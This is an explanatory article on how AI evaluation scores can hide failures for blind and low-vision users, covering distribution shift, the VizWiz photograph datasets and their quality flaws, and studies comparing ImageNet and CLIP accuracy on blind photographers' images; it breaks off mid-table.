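# Evaluating AI systems for users whose inputs differ from the test set: the evidence from blind photographers' images

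## How an average score can hide the users a system fails

Pre-deployment evaluation means testing an AI model's abilities or safety before its developer releases it. Testers run the model on a test set, a fixed collection of inputs whose correct answers they already know, and report the share it answered correctly. The people who typed the questions or took the photographs in the test set are the evaluation population, whether or not anyone chose them on purpose. Users who type or photograph differently can run into failures that no test has shown. The best-documented users of this kind are blind people who photograph things around them for an AI system to identify.

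One of their photographs, sent through VizWiz, shows a tin of Manwich, an American sauce for sloppy joes (minced-beef sandwiches). VizWiz was a phone app through which blind people sent pictures and spoken questions, and it gave its name to a family of datasets. The label curves away from the camera, so only part of the M in the brand name is visible, along with a picture of the finished dish and some tomatoes. In *It's trained by non-disabled people*, Garg, Morgan and colleagues (2025) gave the photograph to four vision-language models (VLMs), which take images and text and answer in text. One model identified the product as Campbell's condensed tomato soup, another as Hunt's tomato sauce, and a third as tomato sauce with no visible brand. The fourth described a tomato-based product whose brand and variety were not fully visible, which is more careful but still not much help to someone planning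 dinner.

A developer could test all four models at length and never see this. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines a benchmark as a standardised test on a fixed set of tasks that its makers designed to represent real-world usage. The report adds that companies and governments rely partly on such tests when they make decisions about releasing a model, although test conditions differ from real use to varying degrees. The definition leaves open whose usage the tasks represent.

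### Three kinds of shift

The technical name for the mismatch is distribution shift: a difference between the inputs on which developers trained or tested a model and the inputs that it meets in use. Write $x$ for an input, here a photograph, and $y$ for its correct answer. A test set then has a distribution $p(x, y)$, which gives the frequency of each pairing of photograph and answer, and real use has a distribution $q(x, y)$ of its own. Either one splits into two factors, in two ways:

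$$p(x, y) = p(x)\,p(y \mid x) = p(y)\,p(x \mid y)$$

Here $p(y \mid x)$ is the distribution of correct answers for a given photograph, and $p(x \mid y)$ is the distribution of photographs of a given thing. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) derives three kinds of shift by holding one factor fixed while the other changes.

In covariate shift, the inputs (which statisticians call covariates) change, but the correct answer for any given input does not: $q(x) \neq p(x)$, while $q(y \mid x) = p(y \mid x)$. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model that learned from daytime images and then works at night, when brightness and contrast are different. Blur can cause the same kind of shift. One model in the work of Garg and colleagues described a blurred tin of light red kidney beans as sliced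 strawberries in syrup, although the correct answer was still kidney beans.

Label shift is a change in how often each answer is correct, without a change in how each thing looks ($q(y) \neq p(y)$, while $q(x \mid y) = p(x \mid y)$). *Environment and Distribution Shift*, in the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, describes an image classifier that learns from 1,000 pictures in each of 1,000 categories and is then used where people photograph some things far more than others. If such a model often misidentified food tins, its score would barely drop on a test where one question in a thousand is about a tin, but it would often fail a user who photographs little else.

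Under concept shift, the photographs are the same but the correct answers differ, so $q(x) = p(x)$ while $q(y \mid x) \neq p(y \mid x)$. The same textbook gives the example of soft drinks, whose names vary across the United States, so the correct answer for one photograph may be "soda" in one state and "pop" in another. The correct answer can also depend on what the user needs. "Beans" is an adequate caption for a reader who can see the tin, but a blind respondent to a survey by Garg and colleagues complained of getting exactly that answer, without being told which beans.

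Concept shift is also hard to notice. Dive into Deep Learning gives the extreme case in which the labels "cat" and "dog" are swapped while the pictures stay identical, so nobody could detect the change by studying the pictures. An evaluator can see that a group's photographs are blurrier, but has to ask the group's members to find out that they need a different answer.

Real groups mix these kinds. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) also describes presentation shift, in which two groups have the same mix of correct answers but the same answer looks different in each. This fits the tin fairly well, because two households may own the same groceries and photograph them differently. As a result, the most likely answer can depend on who took the photograph when most of the label is out of view,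 though not when the whole label is legible, since the photograph is then enough to determine the answer. A picture of tomatoes with no brand name probably shows the front of a product if the photographer can see the screen, but if they can't, it may show the side of almost any tin with tomatoes on it.

A user-driven shift is a distribution shift that arises because a different kind of person produces the inputs. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) include an example in *WILDS*, a collection of ten datasets with naturally occurring shifts. It is a set of product reviews in which nobody who wrote the test reviews also wrote training reviews. They explain that consumer systems often learn from one set of users and then serve another, and can do well on average but badly for some users. For photographs, Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020) point out in *The Many Faces of Robustness* that day-to-day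 handling of a camera changes an object's size in the frame, how much of it other things block, the viewpoint and the zoom. A photographer who cannot check the screen has less control over all of these.

An out-of-distribution input is one of a kind that is rare or absent in the data developers used to train or test a model. The textbook's example is a face detector that did well on every benchmark but failed on close-ups in which the face filled the picture, because its training set had none. The term describes how an input relates to a dataset, not a fault in the input, so the half-visible tin would be ordinary in a dataset that blind photographers had built.

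### What a small group does to the average

Koh and colleagues treat a dataset as a mixture of domains, each with its own distribution and its own weight, and the same bookkeeping works for groups of users. Accuracy is an average of ones (right answers) and zeros (wrong answers), so overall accuracy $A$ is the sum over groups of each group's share times its accuracy:

$$A = \sum_g w_g\, a_g$$

where $w_g$ is the share of inputs that come from group $g$, $a_g$ is the accuracy on those inputs, and the shares add up to 1.

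Take an invented system that is 98% accurate for 99% of its users and 75% accurate for the other 1%, and assume that everyone uses it equally often. Then

$$A = 0.99 \times 98\% + 0.01 \times 75\% = 97.02\% + 0.75\% = 97.77\%$$

The average is only 0.23 percentage points below the majority's score, a difference that many readers of a results table would attribute to noise. But members of the small group get a wrong answer one time in four, compared with one time in fifty for the majority.

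With two groups, the average falls below the majority's score by the small group's share times the gap between the groups, here 0.01 × 23 points. Even if the system got every answer wrong for the 1%, the average would still be 97.02%. The average can also rise while the small group's score falls. Suppose a new version raises the majority's score to 98.3% but lets the small group's fall to 50%. Its overall score is 97.82%, slightly higher than before, so a leaderboard (a public ranking of models by score) would place it above the previous version.

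The formula weights each group by its share of inputs, so a person who photographs every tin in the kitchen counts more than one who asks a question a month. These shares come from the test set and may not match the shares in actual use. If the test set has no inputs from the small group, that group has zero weight and the published score is 98%.

The obvious remedy is to disaggregate the results by reporting a separate score for each group of users or type of input. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) argues for this on leaderboards because overall scores often obscure differences between subject areas, demographic groups and the purposes for which people use a model. Some other summaries reveal less about small groups than one might expect. For the product reviews, Koh and colleagues use the tenth percentile of accuracy across users, which is the score a tenth of the way up a list ordered from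 the worst-served user to the best-served. This is useful for detecting a failure that affects a fifth of users. In the invented example, however, the failing group is only a hundredth of users, so the tenth percentile would be 98% if every user's accuracy matched their group's.

### How a group goes missing from a test

Separate scores need inputs to score, and there are three ways in which a test can lack them.

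The group's members may be absent from the sample. Dive into Deep Learning describes a start-up that wanted to develop a blood test for a disease that mainly affects older men. The company could get blood from patients already in the medical system, but healthy men were harder to recruit, so it used samples donated by university students as its healthy comparison. A classifier could separate the two sets of samples almost perfectly, but they also differed in age, diet, hormone levels and much else. The data included no healthy older men, whom the test most needed to clear. Researchers can take the same shortcut with photographs by collecting them cheaply from photo-sharing sites such as Flickr, which mostly hold pictures that somebody looked at and thought worth posting.

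A test set can also include members of a group but too few to measure the system's accuracy for them reliably. If a group makes up 1% of users, a test set of 1,000 photographs that matches this share contains only ten from the group, and a single lucky guess raises the group's score by ten percentage points. Simson, Fabris and Kern (2024), in *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research*, acknowledge that separate results can be unstable for small groups and see no easy way around it, so they want testers to report the uncertainty along with the score. They object to the common shortcut of merging several small groups into one category, "other". The accuracy for "other" is an average weighted by group size, so it can hide a low score for the smallest group in the category.

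The last route is filtering, where the members took part but someone removed their inputs as poor data. Collection rules can filter inputs before they arrive. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the people who gathered ImageNet, a large and widely used set of labelled photographs, were told to take "photos only", which kept out paintings and drawings. Data cleaning filters inputs after collection. According to Garg and colleagues, earlier researchers studying blind people's photographs often filed the low-quality ones under "other", excluded them from the analysis or left them for future research. The motive is reasonable, since a photograph that nobody can read is a poor test item.

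Filtering is nevertheless the most misleading of the three, because the group still appears in the results. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 40 of a group's 100 photographs are sharp, and that the model gets 95% of those right and 60% of the other 60. The group's accuracy is 74%, but an honest tester who discards the 60 as poor data will report it as 95%. Breaking the results down by group cannot correct this. Pfohl and colleagues argue more generally that when a selection process determines which data are kept, scores by group may be invalid unless the tester states assumptions about how the selection worked.

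### What reaches the model, and what an error costs

None of this requires a model to have information about who is blind. If it receives only a photograph and a question, it gives the same answer whoever sent them, apart from random variation in its output. A person's identity can affect such a model only through the image, the words and the task it receives. If an app adds a note that the user is blind, that note is part of the words.

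Suppose also that the correct answer to a given photograph does not depend on who took it. The gap between two groups then comes entirely from their mix of photographs:

$$a_g = \sum_x p(x \mid g)\, a(x)$$

where $a(x)$ is the model's accuracy on photograph $x$ and $p(x \mid g)$ is how often group $g$ sends it. A blind photographer who happens to take a sharp, centred picture does as well as anyone. A sighted person with unsteady hands in a dim cupboard gets the same errors as a blind person with the same picture. An evaluator who records only that a group scored 75% has therefore missed the useful part, which is what the pictures were like.

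Pfohl and colleagues show that even the best possible model will not in general perform equally well for groups whose data differ, so unequal scores don't prove that a model could do better for the lower-scoring group. A photograph showing half a label, for example, contains less information than one showing the whole label. One way to check whether 75% is close to the best possible score is to test whether people can name the product from the same photographs.

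Who the user is also affects how much harm an error can do. A respondent to the survey by Garg and colleagues had an AI tool identify tinned pears as tinned peaches. Her husband is very allergic to peaches, and she thought he would probably have needed a shot of Benadryl, an antihistamine, if she had used the wrong tin. A sighted cook who gets a wrong caption can check the label, but an accuracy score gives both errors the same weight.

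An evaluator can assign a value to the harm an error causes in each group. Let $c_g$ be the harm from an error to a member of group $g$. The expected harm per input is then $\sum_g w_g (1 - a_g)\, c_g$. In the example of the 99% and the 1%, if errors were equally harmful in both groups, the small group would bear about 11% of the total harm. If an error harms a member of that group 20 times as much, the group bears about 72%. The figure of 20 is arbitrary, and a real one would be hard to defend, but leaving harm out is also a choice, because it amounts to setting every $c_g$ to 1.

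Part of the harm comes from definite answers that the picture does not support. A more useful reply to the owner of the Manwich tin would have said that most of the brand name was out of view and that turning the tin might help. A model abstains when it declines to answer, ideally while stating what information is missing. Abstention is the right response to an unanswerable question, meaning one that the supplied image does not contain enough evidence to answer, but a test that counts every refusal as an error will mark it wrong.

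## How blind photographers' images differ from standard test images

An evaluator can describe a group's inputs before running any model on them. For photographs, the evaluator gathers a large sample, pays people to label what each picture shows and what is wrong with it, and compares the counts with those for a standard test set. Most published counts for photographs by blind and low-vision (BLV) people come from VizWiz.

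### How VizWiz collected its photographs

The app came out in May 2011 for iPhone and Android, and users typically waited nearly two minutes for someone elsewhere to reply. Over four years, 11,045 people used it to ask 72,205 questions, and users agreed to share 48,169 of them anonymously. Gurari, Li and colleagues (2018) turned the shared photographs and questions into a public dataset in *VizWiz Grand Challenge*. They paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small online jobs, to type out the recorded questions so that nobody could identify a user by voice. They dropped 7,477 entries whose question had fewer than two words, and thousands more that showed private or indecent content. The dataset has 31,173 photographs, each with its question.

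The app had put speed first and relayed answers from paid workers, Facebook, Twitter and elsewhere, so the researchers collected new ones. Ten workers in the United States answered each question with a short phrase. They could also reply "unsuitable image" if the picture was too poor to answer from, or "unanswerable" if it did not contain the answer. With ten independent answers, an evaluator can roughly estimate how much sighted people agree. On 72.83% of the questions, more than three workers gave exactly the same answer.

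Two years later, Gurari, Zhao and colleagues presented a larger set in *Captioning Images Taken by People Who Are Blind* (2020). It contains 39,181 photographs from the app's users, 16% of which were submitted without a question. Five workers captioned each photograph. The researchers told them to describe anything that might matter to a blind person and to leave out the quality problems. A worker who could not make out the content pressed a button instead of writing a caption.

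VizWiz users took their own pictures, could not check them, and wanted to know the answers to their questions. None of the 14 earlier question-answering datasets that the 2018 team compared with VizWiz was made this way. Their makers mostly started from existing pictures, often from COCO, a large collection of labelled web photographs, and then had crowd workers, staff or software produce questions about them.

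### Which flaws occur, and how often

An image quality flaw is a labelled defect in a photograph, such as blur or bad lighting. In *Assessing Image Quality Issues for Real-World Problems*, Chiu, Zhao and Gurari (2020) had five workers label each of the 39,181 photographs with any of six flaws, "other" or "none". A label counted if at least two workers chose it. For the photographs with each label, the last two columns below give the share that workers could not recognise and the share of questions that had no answer in the picture.

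| Label | Share of photographs | Unrecognisable | Question unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor framing | 55.6% | 18.9% | 34.1% |
| Blur | 41.0% | 25.5% | 40.7% |
| Needs rotating | 17.5% | 8.3% | 29.3% |
| Too dark | 5.6% | 47.3% | 50.0% |
| Too bright | 5.3% | 40.5% | 52.1% |
| Obstruction, such as a finger over the lens | 3.6% | 47.5% | 54.2% |
| No flaws | 48.4% | 3.9% | 16.4% |
| All photographs | 100% | 14.8% | 28.7% |

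The most common flaws are not the most damaging. Bad lighting and obstructions are rare, but more than 40% of the photographs with either flaw are unrecognisable. Rotation hardly matters to human viewers, because they can turn the picture, and the labelling page had a button for doing so. The framing figure should be treated with some caution, because the workers had to guess what the photographer wanted to capture before they could judge whether part of a "necessary" item was missing.

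Flaws also tend to occur together. Chiu and colleagues measure this with what they call an interrelation index, which compares how often flaw $B$ occurs with and without flaw $A$:

$$I(A,B) = \frac{P(B \mid A) - P(B \mid \bar{A})}{P(B)}$$

Here $\bar{A}$ means that flaw $A$ is absent. An index of zero means the two flaws are unrelated. The index for blur and poor framing is 0.28. Given the overall rates of the two flaws, this implies that about 65% of blurred photographs are also badly framed, compared with about 49% of those that aren't blurred. It also implies that about 27% of all the photographs have both flaws, compared with about 23% if the flaws were unrelated. The link between overexposure and obstruction is stronger, with an index of 1.49, although both flaws are rare. Chiu and colleagues read a large value as a sign that one flaw causes the other. The index can't show that, since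 a single cause, such as holding a tin in one hand and the phone in the other, could produce both.

Chiu and colleagues ran five existing programs for scoring picture quality on the blind photographers' images. The scores for recognisable and unrecognisable pictures overlapped so heavily that none of the programs could separate the two. One likely reason is that researchers usually develop such software on good photographs that they have artificially distorted. One standard collection consists of 779 distorted images made from only 29 originals. Another likely reason is that a poor picture can still show its subject clearly enough to be recognised.

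### How the threshold changes the figures

The 14.8% of photographs that count as unrecognisable owe a lot to the two-vote rule. Gurari and colleagues published the full spread of votes in 2020, from which anyone can work out the share under a different rule:

| Workers who must call a photograph unrecognisable | Share of photographs |
|---|---|
| At least 1 of 5 | 31.5% |
| At least 2 | 14.8% |
| At least 3 | 8.9% |
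| At least 4 | 5.3% |
| All 5 | 2.2% |

The share of photographs counted as hard to use therefore ranges from nearly a third to about one in fifty, depending on how many votes are required. Chiu and colleagues required two votes, while the captioning team gave most weight to the majority figure of 9%. Neither choice is wrong, because a low threshold identifies photographs that some viewers struggle with and a high one identifies those that hardly anybody can use.

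The two-vote rule also makes the flaw counts appear inconsistent. Chiu and colleagues report that roughly half of the photographs (51.6%) have flaws, counting every photograph without the "no flaws" label. Yet 55.6% are labelled as having poor framing. Both figures can be correct because a photograph gets both labels if, for example, two of the five workers tick "none" and the other three tick "framing". At least 4% of the photographs must have both labels. Under the two-vote rule, at least 55.6% of the photographs therefore have a flaw, so "roughly half" is too low.

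Garg and colleagues set a stricter rule in their work on product photographs, to separate clean photographs from flawed ones more clearly. They started from 23,431 of the photographs and kept the 14,398 that showed text and that most workers could recognise. A clean photograph needed at least four votes for "no flaws" and no more than one for any particular flaw. A flawed photograph needed at least four votes for a flaw. The rule classed 2,599 photographs as clean and 5,432 as flawed, and excluded the other 44% of the 14,398. This makes the comparison between the two groups sharper, but it omits the many photographs that people disagree about, which real users also send.

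### Questions that the picture cannot answer

In 2018, Gurari and colleagues counted a question as unanswerable if at least half of its ten answers were "unanswerable" or "unsuitable image", and 28.63% of the questions met this definition. Makers of earlier datasets had mostly assumed that every question could be answered from the picture, which is reasonable if the person writing the question is looking at the picture.

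Poor image quality explains only some of the unanswerable questions. According to Chiu and colleagues, only 30.2% of them came with an unrecognisable photograph. In most of the other cases, people could tell what the picture showed, but the part needed to answer the question was out of view, as when someone asks for an expiry date that is on another side of the packet. Even among photographs labelled as free of flaws, about one question in six was unanswerable.

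Conversely, about 41% of the questions that came with an unrecognisable photograph counted as answerable. The thresholds must explain part of this, since two votes out of five make a photograph unrecognisable, while a question needs five out of ten to be unanswerable. But some questions, such as what colour a shirt is, can also be answered from a very poor picture. An evaluator needs separate labels for quality and answerability, because removing the blurred photographs from a test would remove many answerable questions and leave many unanswerable ones in.

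### What people ask about, and how they ask

VizWiz questions are about as long as those in other datasets, with a median of five words, and the most common is "What is this?" Their openings are more varied. In VizWiz, 27.88% of questions start with a word that begins less than 5% of questions, compared with 13.4% in VQA 2.0, a standard dataset of typed questions about COCO photographs. People say "Hi", "Okay" or "Please" to the app. Some began speaking before the recording started, which left fragments such as "oven set to thanks?" Others could not stop the recording, so it included their complaints about the problem as part of the question.

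The subject matter differs too. For 63% of the photographs in the captioning set, most workers saw text in the image, and many of the captions for these photographs describe "a box of" or "a bag of" something. Of the 3,000 most common answers in VizWiz, only 824 are among the 3,000 most common in VQA 2.0. The overlap is larger for captions, where 54.4% of the 3,000 most common words are also among the 3,000 most common in COCO captions.

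The captioning team also searched the VizWiz captions for the category names used in mainstream datasets. They found 1% of the object categories in ImageNet and 11% of those in COCO, and 18% of the scene categories in SUN and 34% of those in Places205. These figures exaggerate the mismatch because the team counted only exact matches. A caption that mentions a "sofa", for example, would not count towards a category called "couch". All nine object categories shared by ImageNet and COCO appeared in the captions.

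### Medicine packages

A photograph can be recognisable but still useless for its purpose. In *Challenges for Blind and Vision Impaired Users of a Visual Question Answering Tool*, Davis, Xie and Gurari (2019) examined 265 VizWiz photographs of medicine packages. Two people coded each photograph independently and agreed 85% to 95% of the time. They judged only 46% of the photographs legible, although most were presumably recognisable as medicines. In 40% it was clear what information the user wanted, and 40% had little background clutter.

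The fuller version of the study, *Quality of images showing medication packaging from individuals with vision impairments* (2020), adds that only 5% of the photographs contained enough information to answer the user's question definitively. That figure is harder to interpret than the legibility figure, because 134 of the 265 photographs came without a question. The legibility figure matters more now that software often does the reading. In a 2025 survey by Garg and colleagues, more than 45% of the 86 BLV respondents said they would mostly or almost always rely on AI alone to read a medication label.

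### An old app and newer collections

The VizWiz photographs are from the early years of smartphones, and the users who took them were asking a person for help. Phone cameras have improved since then, and some apps now beep or give advice to help a user aim, but taking a good photograph is still difficult. In the same survey, two-thirds of those who answered said that getting a good photograph was the hardest part, and most respondents needed two or three attempts. They rated framing and blur as the flaws that most harmed their captions, and these are also the two most common flaws in the VizWiz counts.

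The labels are also limited by whose judgement they represent. The published questions and answers are in English, and the people who answered the questions lived in the United States. More seriously, sighted workers decided what counted as recognisable. They could zoom in and rotate the picture, but they did not know what the photographer knew from touch, smell or the shelf the packet came from.

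The newer collections are mostly video. *VisAssist* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026) contains 13,413 clips of up to 15 seconds in which visually impaired volunteers filmed something and asked about it aloud. The annotators worked in Chinese and, where the view was inadequate, wrote down how to move the camera. The answer was visible in 90% of the clips, whereas about 71% of VizWiz questions were answerable. This difference does not show that blind people's camera work has improved, because an average clip has about 400 frames, any of which may show the answer, and some volunteers got immediate feedback and could film again. Poor framing remains a leading problem in video. When the answer was missing, the main causes were a target partly or wholly out of the frame and key details that the camera had not captured.

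*EgoBlind* (Xiao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) covers activities that a single photograph captures badly, such as crossing a road or finding an entrance. The team cut 1,329 clips from videos that blind people had posted on platforms such as Bilibili and TikTok, and paired them with 5,311 questions. They found only 541 of the questions in the footage, so most did not come from the people filming. Blind volunteers contributed about 300 more. OpenAI's GPT-4o drafted most of the others, sighted reviewers edited them, and 111 blind volunteers rated a sample on whether a blind person would ask them.

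*VIABench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) covers longer recordings, with 761 videos that average almost four minutes. It labels moments when something covers the lens or the picture is otherwise unusable, so that testers can check whether a model warns the user. Visually impaired people made 530 of the videos. Trained annotators imitated them to film the other 231, because public footage rarely shows someone following step-by-step directions. The imitations make up only about 6% of the running time, but they were made for the task of guiding a user's movements, so results on that task depend partly on how well the annotators imitated a blind person.

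Both video collections also consist largely of material that somebody chose to publish, unlike the VizWiz photographs. Other datasets for BLV users contain no images taken by BLV people. *GuideDog* (2025) has 22,000 images from walking videos on the web, chosen to resemble what a blind pedestrian would encounter. Liu and colleagues object to a similar set of clips from YouTube travel videos because the makers edited them for sighted viewers. Such images can test whether a model recognises a kerb or a parked scooter, but they probably contain few of the flaws that the VizWiz workers counted.

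## Whether standard test scores predict accuracy on these images

If a model's score on a standard test reliably predicted its score on blind photographers' pictures, evaluators could skip testing on those pictures. Two studies from 2023 checked this, one on 100 models and the other on 25. They tested image classifiers, which pick an answer from a list of categories. Developers have since moved to VLMs that answer in free text, such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, two of the four that Garg and colleagues tested. The older studies are still useful because they compared enough models to reveal trends.

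### A hundred classifiers

In the first study, *A New Dataset Based on Images Taken by Blind People*, Bafghi and Gurari tested 100 classifiers built for ImageNet's 1,000 categories. They made their test set, VizWiz-Classification, by searching the VizWiz captions for the names of those categories, and found 505 of them. The captioning team had reported only 1%, so the two searches must have used different matching rules or different lists of categories.

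Bafghi and Gurari dropped category names that were ambiguous or needed expertise, such as dog breeds, and kept photographs whose category appeared in at least two of the five captions. Three crowd workers then marked the objects in each photograph, and a label counted if two agreed. The final set has 8,900 photographs in 200 categories, mostly household things such as mugs, keyboards and pill bottles. A model's answer was correct if it matched any labelled object, which is lenient because more than a third of the photographs have several labels. The set is also easier than what VizWiz users sent, because a photograph was unlikely to be included if captioners could not tell what it showed.

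The performance gap is the average drop from one test to the other:

$$\text{gap} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[A(f_i) - B(f_i)\big]$$

where $A(f_i)$ is the accuracy of model $f_i$ on ImageNet and $B(f_i)$ is its accuracy on the blind photographers' images. The gap was 35.9 percentage points, and the drops for single models ranged from 15.7 to 42.3 points. The best model, VOLO, fell from 87.0% to 57.2%.

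A large gap does not rule out good prediction, since every model might drop in a regular way. A least-squares line through the 100 published pairs of scores is

$$B \approx 0.793\,A - 20.4$$

and it accounts for about 85% of the variation in $B$. ImageNet scores were therefore a fair guide to which models would do better, but a very poor guide to how well they would do. A model with 80% on ImageNet could expect about 43% on these photographs.

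ImageNet scores did not even reliably rank models that scored fairly close together. One version of EfficientNet-B7 scored 84.7% on ImageNet, and the older ResNet-152 scored 78.3%. On the blind photographers' images, ResNet-152 scored 47.5% and EfficientNet-B7 scored 45.0%, so a developer who chose between them by ImageNet score would have picked the worse one for blind users.

### Accuracy above the trend line

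Since better models tend to do better on both tests, a high score on unusual photographs may reflect general ability rather than any special tolerance of them. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, proposed a measure that separates the two. Effective robustness is a model's accuracy on the shifted test minus the accuracy that the trend across models predicts from its standard score:

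$$\rho(f) = B(f) - \beta\big(A(f)\big)$$

where $\beta$ is the trend line. Take a ResNeXt-101 model that had trained on 940 million Instagram pictures before its ImageNet training. It scored 84.2% on ImageNet, so the line above predicts 0.793 × 84.2 − 20.4 = 46.4%. Its actual score was 51.7%, which gives it an effective robustness of +5.3 points.

A model can have a positive value and still be inaccurate. The largest value in the table, about +11, belongs to the least accurate model, a network trained on defocused pictures that scored 31.9% on ImageNet and 16.2% on the blind photographers' images. For a model with such a low ImageNet score, the line predicts under 5%, which is easy to exceed. Taori and colleagues therefore also look at whether a technique raises accuracy on the shifted test.

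Bafghi and Gurari sorted the models into three groups. The 30 standard models averaged −1.3 points of effective robustness, and the 10 trained on extra data averaged +3.7. The other 60, which averaged +0.1, used techniques meant to make a classifier more robust, such as training on noisy, blurred or restyled pictures. ResNet-50, a common classifier, scored 42.9% on the blind photographers' images without any such technique, and all 27 of its robust variants in the table scored lower.

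One robustness technique, AdvProp, did help, although its benefit does not show up in the group average. AdvProp adds adversarial examples to training, which are pictures with small changes chosen to mislead the model. At each of the eight sizes of EfficientNet in the table, models trained with AdvProp were 2.7 to 5.6 points more accurate on the blind photographers' images than those trained without it, while ImageNet scores differed by less than one point. Bafghi and Gurari's conclusion that robustness techniques gave no benefit is right for the group as a whole, but it does not hold for AdvProp.

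### How much of the gap comes from flaws

Accuracy was 41.9 points lower than on ImageNet for photographs with at least one of the six quality flaws. It was 31.6 points lower for photographs labelled "no flaws", so most of the drop occurred without any labelled flaw.

The difference of about 10 points between the clean and flawed sets probably understates the effect of flaws, because some photographs are in both sets. Bafghi and Gurari had quality labels for only 7,147 of the photographs but count 3,949 as clean and 5,193 as flawed, so at least 1,995 must be in both. This happens because of the same two-vote rule that made the earlier flaw counts overlap.

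For single flaws, the losses compared with the clean photographs were:

| Flaw | Photographs | Loss in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Too dark | 287 | 5.3 |
| Blur | 2,528 | 6.0 |
| Poor framing | 3,755 | 7.5 |
| Too bright | 320 | 11.1 |
| Needs rotating | 1,112 | 14.6 |
| Obstruction | 169 | 17.5 |

Bafghi and Gurari warn against firm conclusions about darkness, brightness and obstruction, because so few photographs have these flaws. With 169 photographs, the margin of error on an accuracy score is about seven points either way. Averaging over 100 models does not reduce it much, since they were all tested on the same 169 photographs.

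The figure for rotation is based on more photographs. Rotation hardly bothered the human labellers, but it lowered the classifiers' accuracy more than blur and poor framing did. An evaluator who relied on people's judgement of which photographs were difficult would have missed this.

The clean photographs were difficult partly because of how people photograph things at home. For the ObjectNet test set, researchers hired workers to photograph objects in specified positions and against specified backgrounds. The 100 models scored an average of 3.4 points lower on ObjectNet than on the blind photographers' images. The ObjectNet photographers didn't face the same conditions as blind photographers, so odd angles and ordinary rooms can evidently cause a drop this large by themselves.

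Part of the gap may also come from comparing scores on different sets of categories. Bafghi and Gurari compared accuracy on 200 categories with accuracy on all 1,000 ImageNet categories, whereas Taori and colleagues compare a shifted test with ImageNet pictures from the same categories. The choice of categories can affect accuracy a great deal. ResNet-50 gets 76.1% on the full ImageNet test, but Hendrycks and colleagues report an error rate of 7.9% (92.1% accuracy) on a different set of 200 ImageNet categories, which they chose partly so that mistakes would be obvious ones. A matched comparison for the household categories could make the gap larger or smaller than 36 points.

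### Artificial damage as a substitute

Real flawed photographs are expensive to collect and label, so researchers often use software to damage good ones. ImageNet-C applies 15 kinds of damage, such as noise, blur, fog and heavy compression, to ImageNet's test pictures at five strengths. If ImageNet-C were a good substitute for real flawed photographs, an evaluator could use it to estimate accuracy on blind photographers' images without collecting any.

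Bafghi and Gurari compared scores on ImageNet-C with scores on the real flawed photographs for the 90 models that had both. The slope of the trend line was 0.56, so a model that scored ten points higher on ImageNet-C tended to score only 5.6 points higher on the real photographs. Weak models did about equally well on both, but for a model that scored 60% on ImageNet-C, the trend line through the published scores predicts only about 42% on the real photographs. Gains on ImageNet-C were therefore much larger than the gains blind users would have got from the same models.

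One likely reason is that the two sets contain different flaws. Bafghi and Gurari could match only two types, blur and excess brightness. ImageNet-C has no counterpart to a badly framed tin or a finger over the lens. It also adds its corruptions to pictures that were well composed. If a classifier can't recognise a kettle from an odd angle, learning to ignore noise won't help it recognise the kettle in a noisy picture taken from that angle.

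Another possible reason, according to Bafghi and Gurari, is that developers designed the robustness techniques around ImageNet-C and fitted them too closely to artificial damage. A comparison in their table supports this. Training ResNet-50 with two such techniques, DeepAugment and AugMix, raised its ImageNet-C score from 39.6% to 56.7%, but its score on the real flawed photographs fell from 37.1% to 34.1%.

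Hendrycks and colleagues, who developed DeepAugment, had reached the opposite conclusion, that ImageNet-C is a sound proxy for real damage. They collected 1,000 blurry photographs from Flickr by searching for an object's name plus "blurry". Every technique that helped on ImageNet-C also helped on these photographs, and combining DeepAugment with AugMix gave the lowest error rate. They were replying to Taori and colleagues, who had tested 204 models and found a correlation of only 0.24 between robustness to artificial corruptions and robustness on ImageNetV2, a newly collected version of the ImageNet test set.

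Some of this disagreement arises because the photographs differ. ImageNetV2's pictures aren't deliberately damaged, so tolerance of noise and blur helps less there. The Flickr pictures are blurry, but somebody chose to post them, so other flaws are probably less common. These differences don't settle the disagreement about blur, because the slope for blurred photographs in VizWiz-Classification was only 0.42. The safest reading is that evaluators can use ImageNet-C to check whether a model tolerates a particular kind of damage, but not to estimate its accuracy for blind users.

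### CLIP and objects that are rare in captions

The second study looked at CLIP, a model from OpenAI that learns from pictures and their captions on the web. CLIP has two parts, one for images and one for text, and each turns its input into a list of numbers called an embedding. Training brings the embeddings of matching pictures and captions closer together. To classify a photograph $x$, the user supplies possible labels, and CLIP picks the one whose text embedding $t(c)$ is most similar to the image embedding $v(x)$:

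$$\hat{c} = \arg\max_{c}\ \cos\big(v(x),\, t(c)\big)$$

This is called zero-shot classification because the model gets no example pictures of the categories. CLIP is old, but its image encoder is still used as a component. Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, note that developers often use image encoders of this type to feed pictures into language models.

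Massiceti, Longden and colleagues (2023) tested 25 variants of CLIP in *Explaining CLIP's performance disparities on data from blind/low vision users*. They used VizWiz-Classification and ORBIT for pictures by blind and low-vision people, and COCO and Open Images, two standard sets of web photographs, for comparison. ORBIT consists of phone videos in which 67 participants filmed their own belongings. Each task had the same number of possible labels for every dataset.

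Accuracy averaged 15.0 points lower on the BLV pictures. The gap ranged from 6.7 points, for the largest model with two billion training pairs, to 22.8 points, for a small model with 14 million. Even the widest gap is well below the 36 points in the first study, but the tasks are too different to treat this as progress, because choosing among a limited set of labels is easier than choosing among 1,000.

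Part of the difficulty came from the objects in the pictures. Three annotators picked out 55 ORBIT objects that assist BLV people, such as white canes, braille displays and the liquid level indicators that warn when a cup is nearly full. CLIP then chose a label for each object from 20 options. To keep the comparison fair, the 19 wrong labels always named ordinary objects. The table gives the average accuracy of the 25 CLIP variants, with labels alone and with five example pictures of each object.

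| | Labels only, object alone | Labels only, cluttered scene | Five pictures, object alone | Five pictures, cluttered scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary objects | 58.9% | 50.9% | 88.3% | 69.1% |
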